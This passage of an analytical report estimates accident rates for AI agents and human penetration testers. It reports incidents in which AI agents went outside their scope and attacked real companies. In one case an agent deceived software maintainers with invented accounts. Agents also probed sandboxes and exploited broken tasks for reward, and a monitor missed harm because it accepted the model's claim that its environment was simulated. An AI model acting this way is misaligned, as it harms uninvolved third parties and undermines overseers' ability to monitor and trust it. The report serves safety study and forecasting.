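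Part of that gap could be reasonable, because the original model's prompt falsely stated that it had no internet access. Suppose the prompt made the model 99% sure that everything was simulated, and each sign of reality was 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign would raise the probability of the real internet from 1% to about 17%. Two independent signs would raise it to about 80%, and three to about 99%. The model could therefore reasonably dismiss the first sign, but not hundreds of them, even allowing for some overlap between them.

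The share of the model's answers acknowledging that its actions might affect real systems also fell as the evidence grew. Anthropic measured this by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model about the possibility. The share was as high as 88% shortly after the model committed to the package, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package.

When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then cut this to 2% or less when challenged. Even 2% is high for an attack on strangers, because a model that goes ahead whenever it estimates a 2% chance that the target is real will, if its estimates are accurate,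 attack a real target about once in 50 such decisions.

The evidence for recklessness comes from replays in which researchers changed what the model saw just before it committed to the package. When they added signs that the registry was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45%, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

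In these experiments, another AI model supplied the responses to the replayed actions and AI graders classified most of the results, so Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state, and found weak hints that Mythos 5 had more doubts than it wrote down. Those tools can produce false explanations, so the hints add little to the case for biased reasoning. That case is convincing without them, because the model accepted less risk of real harm as the signs of it accumulated.

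### Replicating the behaviour in a simulation

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would behave. In one scenario, an agent attempted a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, agents had coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in.

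| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

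Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models, did far better than Mythos 5. The coding column looks like real progress, but the hacking column doesn't show steady improvement, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did less harm than either of the newest models. Anthropic warns against using the results to rank models precisely.

It also warns against reading the percentages as rates for real tests. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. The models were also right to think they were in a simulation. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, its reasoning described the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors.

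The simulated rate may be too high if a model that recognises a simulation acts more freely because nobody can get hurt, or too low if the model suspects it is being tested and acts more carefully than it would elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Until someone settles that, a forecaster should not treat 31% or 33% as an upper or a lower limit.

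### The UK institute's evaluation

The UK's AISI gave the agents in its July evaluation internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project that it apparently took to be part of its exercise. It found the project by searching for ones related to the exercise, then wrote to the maintainers under invented names. When an outsider publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It used a second account to back up the denial, and planned to wait a few minutes so that the support would look independent. It also edited earlier posts to make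 them seem harmless.

The maintainer's refusal prevented the worst outcome, but the agent did briefly gain access to an isolated environment where a member of the public, suspicious of the code, had run it. This was arguably an intrusion, though a minor one, since the person was using that environment to contain suspect code. The agent also left public messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, so those later runs are not fully independent of the first.

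Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. Timing a reply to look independent is plainly meant to mislead the reader, but the institute isn't sure the agent knew that the reader was real. The agent may have thought the reader was a character in the exercise. Its actions are good evidence that it would deceive someone to finish a task, but weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it believed was real.

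### Tasks with no permitted solution

In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made agents wrongly believe that they could not solve the task within its scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. In Irregular's exercises, the research model and the early Opus 4.6 also went out of scope after their targets had become unreachable. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

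In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a hacking evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to study the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by accident, because the flaws they were supposed to exploit could not get them in. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR quotes agents who recognised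 that the attack was outside their assigned task and found reasons to take part anyway. The agents exchanged messages throughout, so a forecaster should not treat their choices as 700 independent decisions.

Broken tasks may also do harm during training. Axios reports that OpenAI found that in one training run its agents increasingly exploited their environment when the proper tools were missing or faulty, and that some received a reward for it. Anthropic found similar behaviour in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords or invented data, and reasoned that this was fine because the websites were not real. The websites were in fact simulated, but a model that learns in thousands of simulated environments may come to assume that any environment it is unsure about is simulated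 too.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training. It had early versions of training tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It regrets leaving them out of the final Mythos 5, which it did partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a version of the model with more such alignment tasks. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

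Ordinary penetration tests can also be impossible, because a well-defended client may have no way in within the agreed scope and time. A human tester reports this and still gets paid. An agent that has learned to treat anything short of a flag as failure has a reason to look outside the scope, so out-of-scope actions could be more likely with the best-defended clients. Before a test, a forecaster should ask whether the agent can report failure and stop. For an evaluation with a set solution, they should also ask whether anyone has confirmed that the solution works.

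### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled safeguards attacked real targets. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the testers also did not tell the agents what they must not do on the internet. On this view, the attacks resulted from the testers' instructions and setup. Semafor accepts that the agents were doing what their testers had asked, but points out that the lying conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

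Anthropic got better evidence about the models from replays that kept the situation the same and changed the model. At the point where Mythos 5 had originally committed to publishing its package, it held back in about 23% of replays, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back in all of them. The test was equally badly designed for every model, so its design cannot explain the difference.

The comparison came out differently for another incident. When researchers replayed the moment at which the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of replays and Opus 5 in almost none. A forecaster therefore cannot label one model safe and another reckless in general. Each replay covered only one turn and followed another model's earlier actions, so it is only a rough guide to what the tested model would have done from the start.

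Anthropic's September explanation fits the Mythos 5 case better than its July one. A badly isolated test gave the model the opportunity, and the model then explained away good reasons to stop. UK AISI's incident is harder to judge because nobody knows whom the agent thought it was deceiving. But UK AISI, too, now seems to see a problem with the model, since it titled its October follow-up *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

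METR could provide a more independent answer. It signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR's Hugging Face investigation was too narrow to establish either. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, dealt mainly with one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

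Biased reasoning can also undermine supervision. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, an AI system that checks an agent's past actions for sabotage or serious recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A forecaster who learns that a monitor will watch a test can ask whether it judges the agent's actions or the agent's account of them.

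### Do human testers talk themselves into continuing?

People certainly do this outside security testing. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level of apparent electric shock, even after the supposed victim pounded on the wall. Psychologists still argue about how many suspected the shocks were fake. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing part of a company if they had chosen it themselves. Mythos 5's growing certainty after it committed to a plan looks a little like the students' behavior.

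There is less evidence about security testers. The nearest case in the accident record is Tom Duff's clean-up at Bell Labs, where he ran the removal program three times before blaming it for the crashes. Duff was trying to repair damage and was slow to identify the cause, but nothing suggests that he thought the crashes were harmless.

Accident reports rarely record a tester's reasoning. Duggan wrote that the testers at the gas utility had been careless, but did not say whether one of them had noticed the pipeline network and decided it was probably in scope. An agent's transcript would show that thought. Some accidents blamed on carelessness may therefore have involved rationalising by human testers, and the lack of reported cases is poor evidence that it is rare.

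Human testers can phone the client, and they risk prosecution or losing their job if they guess wrong about permission. They also don't seriously doubt that the internet is real. A tester might persuade themselves that a client had arranged access to another company's system, as Opus 4.7 did, but would be very unlikely to decide that the other company was part of a simulation.

The human record should therefore get little weight for agents that assume they have permission, and close to zero for agents that think nothing around them is real. The near-zero weight applies mainly to evaluations and other artificial exercises. An agent testing a real client's network, under instructions that plainly describe it as real, has less reason to believe it is in a simulation, though Mythos 5 needed an unambiguous statement before it gave up that belief.

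## What accident rate the human record supports

A transfer weight is useful only with a human accident rate to apply it to, and nobody appears to have published a sound rate for penetration tests. A few sources give the number of tests, scans or respondents they cover. These sources support some rough limits on the rate, but each lacks something a forecaster needs.

Famous accidents such as the gas utility's shutdown don't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many tests went well. Clients and testers normally keep results confidential, so a ten-minute outage rarely becomes public, while dramatic stories circulate for decades. Duggan's story of the robot arm has no date, so someone who hears a similar story can't tell whether it describes a second accident. Leite, who had never seen a collection of such accidents, asked other testers for theirs in 2008.

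Incidents can also become well known for reasons other than damage. In September 2019 police in Iowa arrested employees of the testing firm Coalfire, and the charges lasted until the following February. The case "rocked the pentesting space", according to Rapid7, but nothing had crashed. The problem was a misunderstanding about what a penetration test is and what this one covered.

### Surveys of testers and clients

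Rapid7's survey of 206 engagements has a clear sample and period, which is rare. Its testers recorded the hours they worked, the flaws they found, the passwords they obtained and whether the client detected the test. The published results include no count of outages or lost data. Some tests may still have caused damage, because testers' mistakes would not necessarily appear in a report on clients' weaknesses. A count would also describe only one company's staff and methods.

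Surveys of clients are larger but even less helpful. *The State of Pentesting 2025* (2025), from Pentera, a company that sells automated testing, covers 500 chief information security officers. The 36% figure for unplanned downtime in Security Magazine's summary is the share of security chiefs who reported downtime after a breach, meaning a real attack, not the share of tests that went wrong.

Other surveys measure fear of disruption, but not how often tests cause outages. Cloud Security Alliance's *Aligning Security Testing with IT Infrastructure Changes* notes that some organisations hesitate to commission tests because of potential downtime. The Intruder survey of security leaders also recorded worries about disruption to live systems.

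A better survey would ask respondents how many tests they were involved in last year and how many of those caused an outage. Asking whether a test has *ever* caused one is misleading, because the answer also depends on how many tests the respondent has been involved in. If one test in 500 causes an outage, as in the earlier example, a client that has commissioned 20 tests has a 4% chance of having seen one, while a tester who has done 250 has a 39% chance.

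### Attacks on live financial systems

Financial regulators have the most promising records. In the UK's CBEST programme, launched in 2014, testers imitate real attackers against important financial institutions. The EU has a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, for which the European Central Bank (ECB) is the contact point. *Varying shades of red* (Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong, 2019) contrasts such exercises with ordinary penetration tests, which take weeks rather than months and typically have little interaction with live systems.

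Voluntary TIBER tests began in the EU in May 2018, according to *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. The ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023) puts the total above 100 by April 2023. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) gives twelve weeks as the length of the attack phase. At that length, 100 tests add up to 1,200 weeks of simulated attacks on working financial systems. No central bank seems to have published how many of the tests caused damage.

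The secrecy is deliberate. In the Dutch programme that Hielkema and Kleijmeer describe, supervisors receive a summary and can read the details only at the institution's premises. Experts exchange lessons in person at small confidential meetings, rather than in writing. Kleijmeer and colleagues found that all the schemes they compared, including CBEST, provide for sharing lessons more widely, but typically in anonymised and aggregated form. The tests are also covert, which is a core principle of the *ART framework* (2026), a newer scheme from the Dutch central bank (DNB), so the IT department may log an outage as an ordinary fault.

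Danmarks Nationalbank's *Testing with ethical hackers continues in the financial sector* (2021) says Denmark kept its programme because of "good experiences with the tests". A central bank is unlikely to write that after a series of serious outages, but it might after two or three short ones.

Even a full count of accidents in TIBER tests would probably understate the danger of ordinary tests on live systems. TIBER tests cover large institutions, and a small internal team supervises the testers at each one. Under ECB guidance (2025), that team's leader can suspend a test to prevent damage or disruption and, in exceptional cases, continue it with the defenders' knowledge. A cheaper test may have nobody who can do this.

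The authorities may already have the missing figures. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test summaries requires each summary to list the risk management measures taken and any deviations from the test plan. Someone with access to the summaries could probably count the near misses, and perhaps the accidents.

### Scans of the whole internet

Internet-wide scans have by far the largest exposure. The company Censys continually scans the public internet to keep a searchable map of the machines on it. Durumeric and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, put its traffic at about 26.5 million probes a second, or 2.3 trillion a day. They report one notable incident that harmed a large number of devices, in which a probe that followed its protocol's rules triggered a bug in some Juniper routers. Censys stopped the scan, worked with Juniper while Juniper tested a patch and updated devices, and then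 slowly resumed scanning.

Dividing one incident by trillions of probes gives a tiny rate that means very little, because nearly all the probes repeat earlier ones, and a router that survived a probe yesterday will usually survive the same probe today. It is better to count kinds of probe, because each new kind could trigger an unknown bug. Censys has built support for hundreds of protocols. If that means 200 kinds of probe, one harmful kind is a rate of 0.5%, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. The true rate here is the chance that a new kind of probe does widespread damage when a careful team introduces it gradually. The estimate may miss smaller accidents, because the team might never have learned of a probe that crashed only a few devices.

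Machines on the public internet are also unusually robust. A typical cloud server receives about 20 probes a minute from all scanners combined, so a device that crashes easily won't stay in service there long. More fragile equipment usually sits inside company networks, where a penetration tester may be the first person to scan it. Censys also never tries to exploit a flaw or bypass a login, so its record doesn't cover accidents that happen after a tester breaks in.

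Complaints are a poor substitute for a count of damaged devices. In 2014 researchers reported 208 requests to leave networks out of their scans, which led them to exclude 0.15% of public addresses. Censys now scans far more aggressively, yet it excludes only 39 organisations, with 0.03% of addresses. The counts are not quite comparable, because Censys requires proof of network ownership and cancels exclusions after a year. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, a retrospective on a popular scanning tool, found that most owners do not ask again when an exclusion expires. Some may no longer object, and others may not know that the scans have resumed.

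People also complain about scans that did no harm. The ZMap team found that some harmless connections appear in a server's logs as failed logins, which alarms its operators. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) points out that even benign scans add noise for people who monitor networks for attacks. This may be why the four organisations that asked Censys to exclude the largest blocks of addresses are all universities, where such monitoring is common. Complaint counts can therefore overstate the number of accidents, though they can also understate it because many owners never connect a crash with a scan.

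### Industrial databases and insurance claims

The best-known collection of industrial accidents is the Repository of Industrial Security Incidents, which grew out of a Canadian database from the early 2000s. It contains a few hundred cases, mostly from before 2015, gathered from voluntary reports and public sources. Unlike most lists of cyber attacks, it includes accidents, so a forecaster can search it for cases in which a scan stopped a plant.

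The repository has no count of the tests that went well. If 5 of 250 recorded incidents had followed a security test, testing would be the cause of 2% of those incidents, but the share of tests that cause an incident could be far higher or lower, depending on how many plants had tests and how many reported their accidents.

Insurers have better denominators for a rate, since they know how many policies they have sold and for how long. A testing firm's liability insurer could also ask how many tests it has done. To use invented numbers, 30 claims for accidental damage from 300,000 tests by insured firms would be a claim rate of 1 in 10,000. No insurer seems to have published real figures. Public studies of cyber claims usually group them under headings such as ransomware, fraud and staff mistakes, with none for security tests.

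A claim rate would also leave out most minor accidents. Business interruption policies commonly pay only after an outage lasts several hours, and a client whose server was down for 20 minutes is more likely to complain to the tester than to sue. Contracts often limit the tester's liability too. Insurance records could show how often tests cause expensive disputes, which is a much narrower question than how often they cause accidents.

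The table compares the available counts.

| Source | Sample | Period | Harm recorded | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 206 engagements | June 2019 to June 2020 | None published | One firm describing its own work |
| Pentera | 500 security chiefs | 2025 report | Downtime after real attacks | Measures the wrong cause |
| ECB | More than 100 TIBER tests | Up to April 2023 | None published | Large institutions and close supervision |
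| *Censys* | Hundreds of protocols | About ten years | One incident affecting many devices | Hardy devices, small failures missed |
| Industrial repository | A few hundred incidents, tests not counted | Mostly before 2015 | Any incident in industrial control | Voluntary reports, successes missing |
| Insurance claims | Policies, tests not counted | Varies | Losses large enough to claim | Minor accidents missing |

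### What a clean record can rule out

Even a series of tests with no accidents says something about the rate. Suppose each test has the same independent chance p of doing damage. The chance that n tests in a row do none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 30 clean tests the limit is about 10%, with 100 it is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. A firm that has done 300 tests without an accident can therefore rule out a rate above 1%, but not a rate of 1 in 200. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests. (The hospital example near the start of this report used a two-sided interval, for which the figure is about 3.7/n in large samples.)

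If all of Rapid7's 206 engagements had been harmless, the upper limit on the accident rate would be about 1.5%. For 100 harmless TIBER tests, it would be 3%. Neither limit is usable yet, because nobody has said that all the tests were harmless.

The rule also assumes independent tests, and many are not. A client that commissions a test every year has much the same network each time, and one firm's testers share tools and habits. Statisticians often allow for this by calculating an effective number of tests,

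n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of tests per client and ρ is how strongly their outcomes correlate, from 0 to 1. If 300 clean tests consist of ten for each of 30 clients and ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 81 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 1% to 3.7%.

### Correcting for unreported accidents

If people report each accident with probability r, the true number is roughly the published number divided by r. If they report one accident in ten, five published accidents imply about 50 in total. But r is a guess. The same five accidents would imply about ten in total if r were 50%, and about 500 if it were 1%.

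The same correction raises the upper limit that a clean record supports. If outsiders have heard of no accidents in n tests, the limit becomes about 3/(n × r). Suppose the press had heard of no accidents from 100 TIBER tests, and it learns of one accident in ten (r = 0.1). The limit would be 30% instead of 3%, so the lack of press reports would not rule out an accident rate high enough to worry banks.

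Using one value of r for every accident causes a further error, because serious accidents are much more likely to become public. Suppose 10,000 tests cause 200 minor accidents and 10 major ones, and 2% of the minor and 80% of the major ones are reported. The published record then contains 4 minor accidents and 8 major ones. A forecaster who multiplies both counts by ten would estimate 120 accidents, 80 of them major. That total is too low by almost half, and the estimate for major accidents is eight times the true number.

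Two overlapping lists would allow a better estimate of r. For example, testers might confidentially report 40 accidents and the owners of the same systems 30, with 12 appearing on both lists. The testers would then have reported 12 of the owners' 30, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all accidents, the true total would be 40/0.4, or 100. Big accidents are likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimated total too low, but it would still be better than a guess. Confidentiality currently prevents outsiders from matching the lists.

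### From a device to a whole test

The 17% crash rate from CERN's laboratory scans has a proper denominator, but it is a rate per industrial device under one full scan, and a penetration test covers a whole network. If k devices each crash independently with probability p, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a plant with 20 such devices, a rate of 17% per device gives a 98% chance of at least one crash. If the devices are identical and all crash or survive together, the chance stays at 17%. CERN's figure doesn't apply to a web shop that has no industrial devices.

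A real tester may also skip the controllers or use a gentler scan, and some crashes would do no damage that anyone noticed. Converting CERN's figure into a rate per test would require knowing how many fragile devices each test reaches and what the tester sends them. Nobody has published this information for a representative set of tests.

### A range for forecasters to start from

A forecaster who needs a starting range must choose it by judgement. A range of 0.1% to 3% seems reasonable for the chance that an ordinary penetration test causes a noticeable, unplanned disruption. At 3%, a tester who did 20 tests a year would cause a disruption about every 20 months, and clients would probably treat outages as a routine part of testing. At 0.1%, the same tester would cause one every 50 years, and Leite and a few colleagues could hardly have collected several examples from their own careers unless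 they had seen a very large number of tests.

This argument is weak because it relies on impressions of the trade and one mailing-list post. No published count rules out a rate somewhat outside the range. The rate could easily be higher for tests that reach old factory equipment, and it should be close to zero for reviews of program code. Accidents that cause days of downtime or permanent data loss must be rarer than disruptions in general, but the record does not show by how much.

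## What accident rate the agent record supports

Agents' accidents are easier to count than human testers', because each evaluation run leaves a searchable transcript. Anthropic and the UK institute have both published how many runs they searched and how many of those runs included an action the agent should not have taken. One rate is nearly 2,000 times the other.

### Anthropic's three denominators

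In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found intrusions in six, or about 4 in 100,000. Four of those six were attempts at one exercise and hit the same company, so there were three separate incidents, or about 2 in 100,000 runs. With only three incidents, even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 in 100,000.

The count rose in August, when Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR and noticed a set with internet access that its first search had missed. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, which brought the number of runs involved to seven. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of agents working for other agents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts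 it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, and seven in 9.2 million is just under 1 in a million. Neither is a useful accident rate for security tests, because most of those transcripts probably involved no hacking task. The 141,006 runs are a better denominator, but they don't include the transcripts that the first search missed. Anthropic does not seem to have published the number of missed transcripts, so a forecaster who counts the seventh run has no matching denominator for it.

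### The UK institute's 122 runs

Nine of AISI's ten runs with out-of-scope actions were by Mythos 5 and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
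| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

These ranges are too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. Some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

The 8% also comes from an evaluation that AISI investigated because something had gone wrong in it, so it may overstate the rate across all evaluations. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests, and in August it was still auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. If it had run ten evaluations of this size and the other nine were clean, the overall rate would be 0.8%. To a lesser extent, the 8% may be too low, because AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and may have stopped some agents before they went out of scope.

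### Why the two rates differ

Part of the difference comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic's six runs all involved intrusions, while AISI's ten include failed attempts and misleading messages. In the only AISI run that involved anything like an intrusion, an agent briefly got into the isolated environment of a member of the public. If only intrusions are counted, AISI's rate is 1 in 122, or 0.8%, and the gap shrinks from about 1,900-fold to about 190-fold.

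Internet access could account for much of the rest. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in every run, but most of Anthropic's hacking evaluations are supposed to be sealed off from the internet. An agent in a properly sealed environment cannot intrude on anyone, even if it acts recklessly.

The models and tasks differed too. Mythos 5 made up 35% of AISI's runs. Anthropic has run hacking evaluations since February 2025 and has not said how many of its 141,006 runs used older models that were less able to break into anything. Run length also matters. Anthropic's seven runs with intrusions each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and AISI's worst sequence lasted 34.5 hours. An agent that solves an easy exercise in 20 minutes has little time to stray outside it, so a rate per run that includes many short runs understates the risk of long ones. A rate per hour would allow a fairer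 comparison, but neither organisation has published total hours.

### Runs that could reach a real target

A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent could have reached somebody else's system. Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". This could mean either that the connection was open in all of them or that Anthropic could not rule out an open connection until it had searched.

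The intrusion rate depends heavily on what share of runs had an open connection. The table shows the rate for different shares, assuming that all six runs with intrusions had one.

| Share of runs with an open connection | Number of such runs | Intrusions per such run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| 10% | about 14,100 | 0.04% |
| 1% | about 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | about 141 | 4% |

Nothing published shows whether the share was closer to 1% or 100%. If it was 1%, Anthropic's rate would be about half of AISI's 0.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it was 100%, agents with a way out would almost never have used it to break into anything.

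An even narrower denominator would be the number of times Anthropic ran the exercise whose fictional company shared a real company's name. Four of those runs ended in attacks on the real company. Four in ten runs would be a rate of 40%, and four in 1,000 would be 0.4%. For each exercise, a forecaster needs to know how many runs there were, how many had an open connection and how long they lasted. Anthropic probably has most of this information.

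### Intrusions that nobody found

A count based on victims' complaints would have been zero in July, because neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic's own monitoring was also limited. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

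Anthropic began the July search on a Thursday and had identified three incidents by the next day. It later accepted that working so quickly had led it to miss the fourth. The larger search found all four again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it found everything. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it ran the larger search, so they were an easier test than unknown incidents.

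Searches can also fail because the transcript is wrong. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found 7% of the transcripts it examined from that incident were spoofed. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence. But a count based on transcripts cannot include actions that an agent kept out of them.

Even a perfect search for serious intrusions would miss milder incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Its tests had also produced a fabricated homicide report that reached the authorities in Philadelphia, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross,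 2026) reports that the agents turned to the live visa site after their practice environments failed to load. These cases don't belong in the count, because filling in a public form is not an intrusion and the agents were not doing a security test. The 19 applications in August came after Anthropic had begun tightening its hacking evaluations, so those fixes had evidently not covered agents that browse the web. Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

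### Intrusions that nobody announced

OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed intrusions from Irregular's exercises without saying how many runs they searched. Google had three runs with intrusions, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), and OpenAI and Meta had at least one each. Anthropic's seven bring the total to at least 12, but only Anthropic's have any kind of denominator.

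Other cases became public only because outsiders found them. Willison lists a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, that three researchers revealed in September. Researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on public wikis, and Wikimedia found traces of them on its own sites when it looked. These agents were apparently in training or doing web research, so most of the cases would not count as security tests, but they are still good evidence that developers' announcements are incomplete. OpenAI itself has described a continuing review that kept finding a few more accounts its models had accessed on outside services.

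Disclosure may be improving. Cross reports that, after the visa applications, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately, and called the requirement "not optional". If companies comply, announced incidents will rise even if agents behave no worse, so a rise in announcements after October 2026 would not by itself show that the accident rate had risen.

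The incidents at the four developers all came from Irregular's exercises, so as evidence of how often an evaluation programme leaves a connection open, they are closer to one observation than four. They provide more evidence about the models, because models from each of the four companies found and used an open connection at least once.

### Safeguards switched off

The models in all these exercises ran without the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic later tested its safeguards on the transcripts and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. The filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. These results are encouraging, but three incidents are too few to rule out that the filters would miss more than half of such attacks.

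So the evaluation rates are probably too high for ordinary customers, whose models have the filters on, but they may be about right for security testing. A filter that blocks attacks also blocks much of a penetration tester's work, and Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards. An agent used for a penetration test of a hospital's network may therefore be no more restricted than the agents in the evaluations, though its scope should be clearer.

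### Authorised tests on live networks

The most relevant evidence would come from agents testing real networks with the owner's permission. The ARTEMIS study of December 2025 is the best-known trial of this kind. Researchers from Stanford and other institutions had ten professional testers and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, directed a group of language-model agents and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

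The study measured skill, mainly by the number and seriousness of the flaws each participant found. Its sample was far too small to measure safety, and even a trial without accidents could not have shown which group was safer. If ARTEMIS and the six other agents had each completed one run without damage, the 95% upper limit on their accident rate would still be about 35%. For ten people with the same record, it would be about 26%. The models in the study are also a year old, and no later field trial appears to have published a count of disruptions from a larger sample.

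Companies that sell autonomous testing have run far more tests. Horizon3.ai claims that its product NodeZero has run more than 100,000 penetration tests and is safe to use on live systems. If that many independent tests had caused no outages, the upper limit on the outage rate would be about 3 in 100,000, far lower than the human record can support. But the company does not seem to have published a count of outages, and it has an obvious commercial interest in the claim. Customers may also run the same test on the same network every week, and these repeats add little evidence. And NodeZero has relied largely on conventional software to plan its attacks, so its record may be a poor guide to an agent that improvises.

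The company XBOW reported that in 2025 its AI system reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of security flaws, after submitting about 1,000 reports. The figure includes only successes, because attempts that found nothing or broke something produce no report.

An independent auditor could settle much of this by asking such firms how many distinct networks they tested, how many tests they ran, and how many times a customer reported an outage or data loss. Until then, these companies' claims show that agents can do a great deal of testing without a public scandal, but not that they do it safely.

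### Developers' tests of destructive actions

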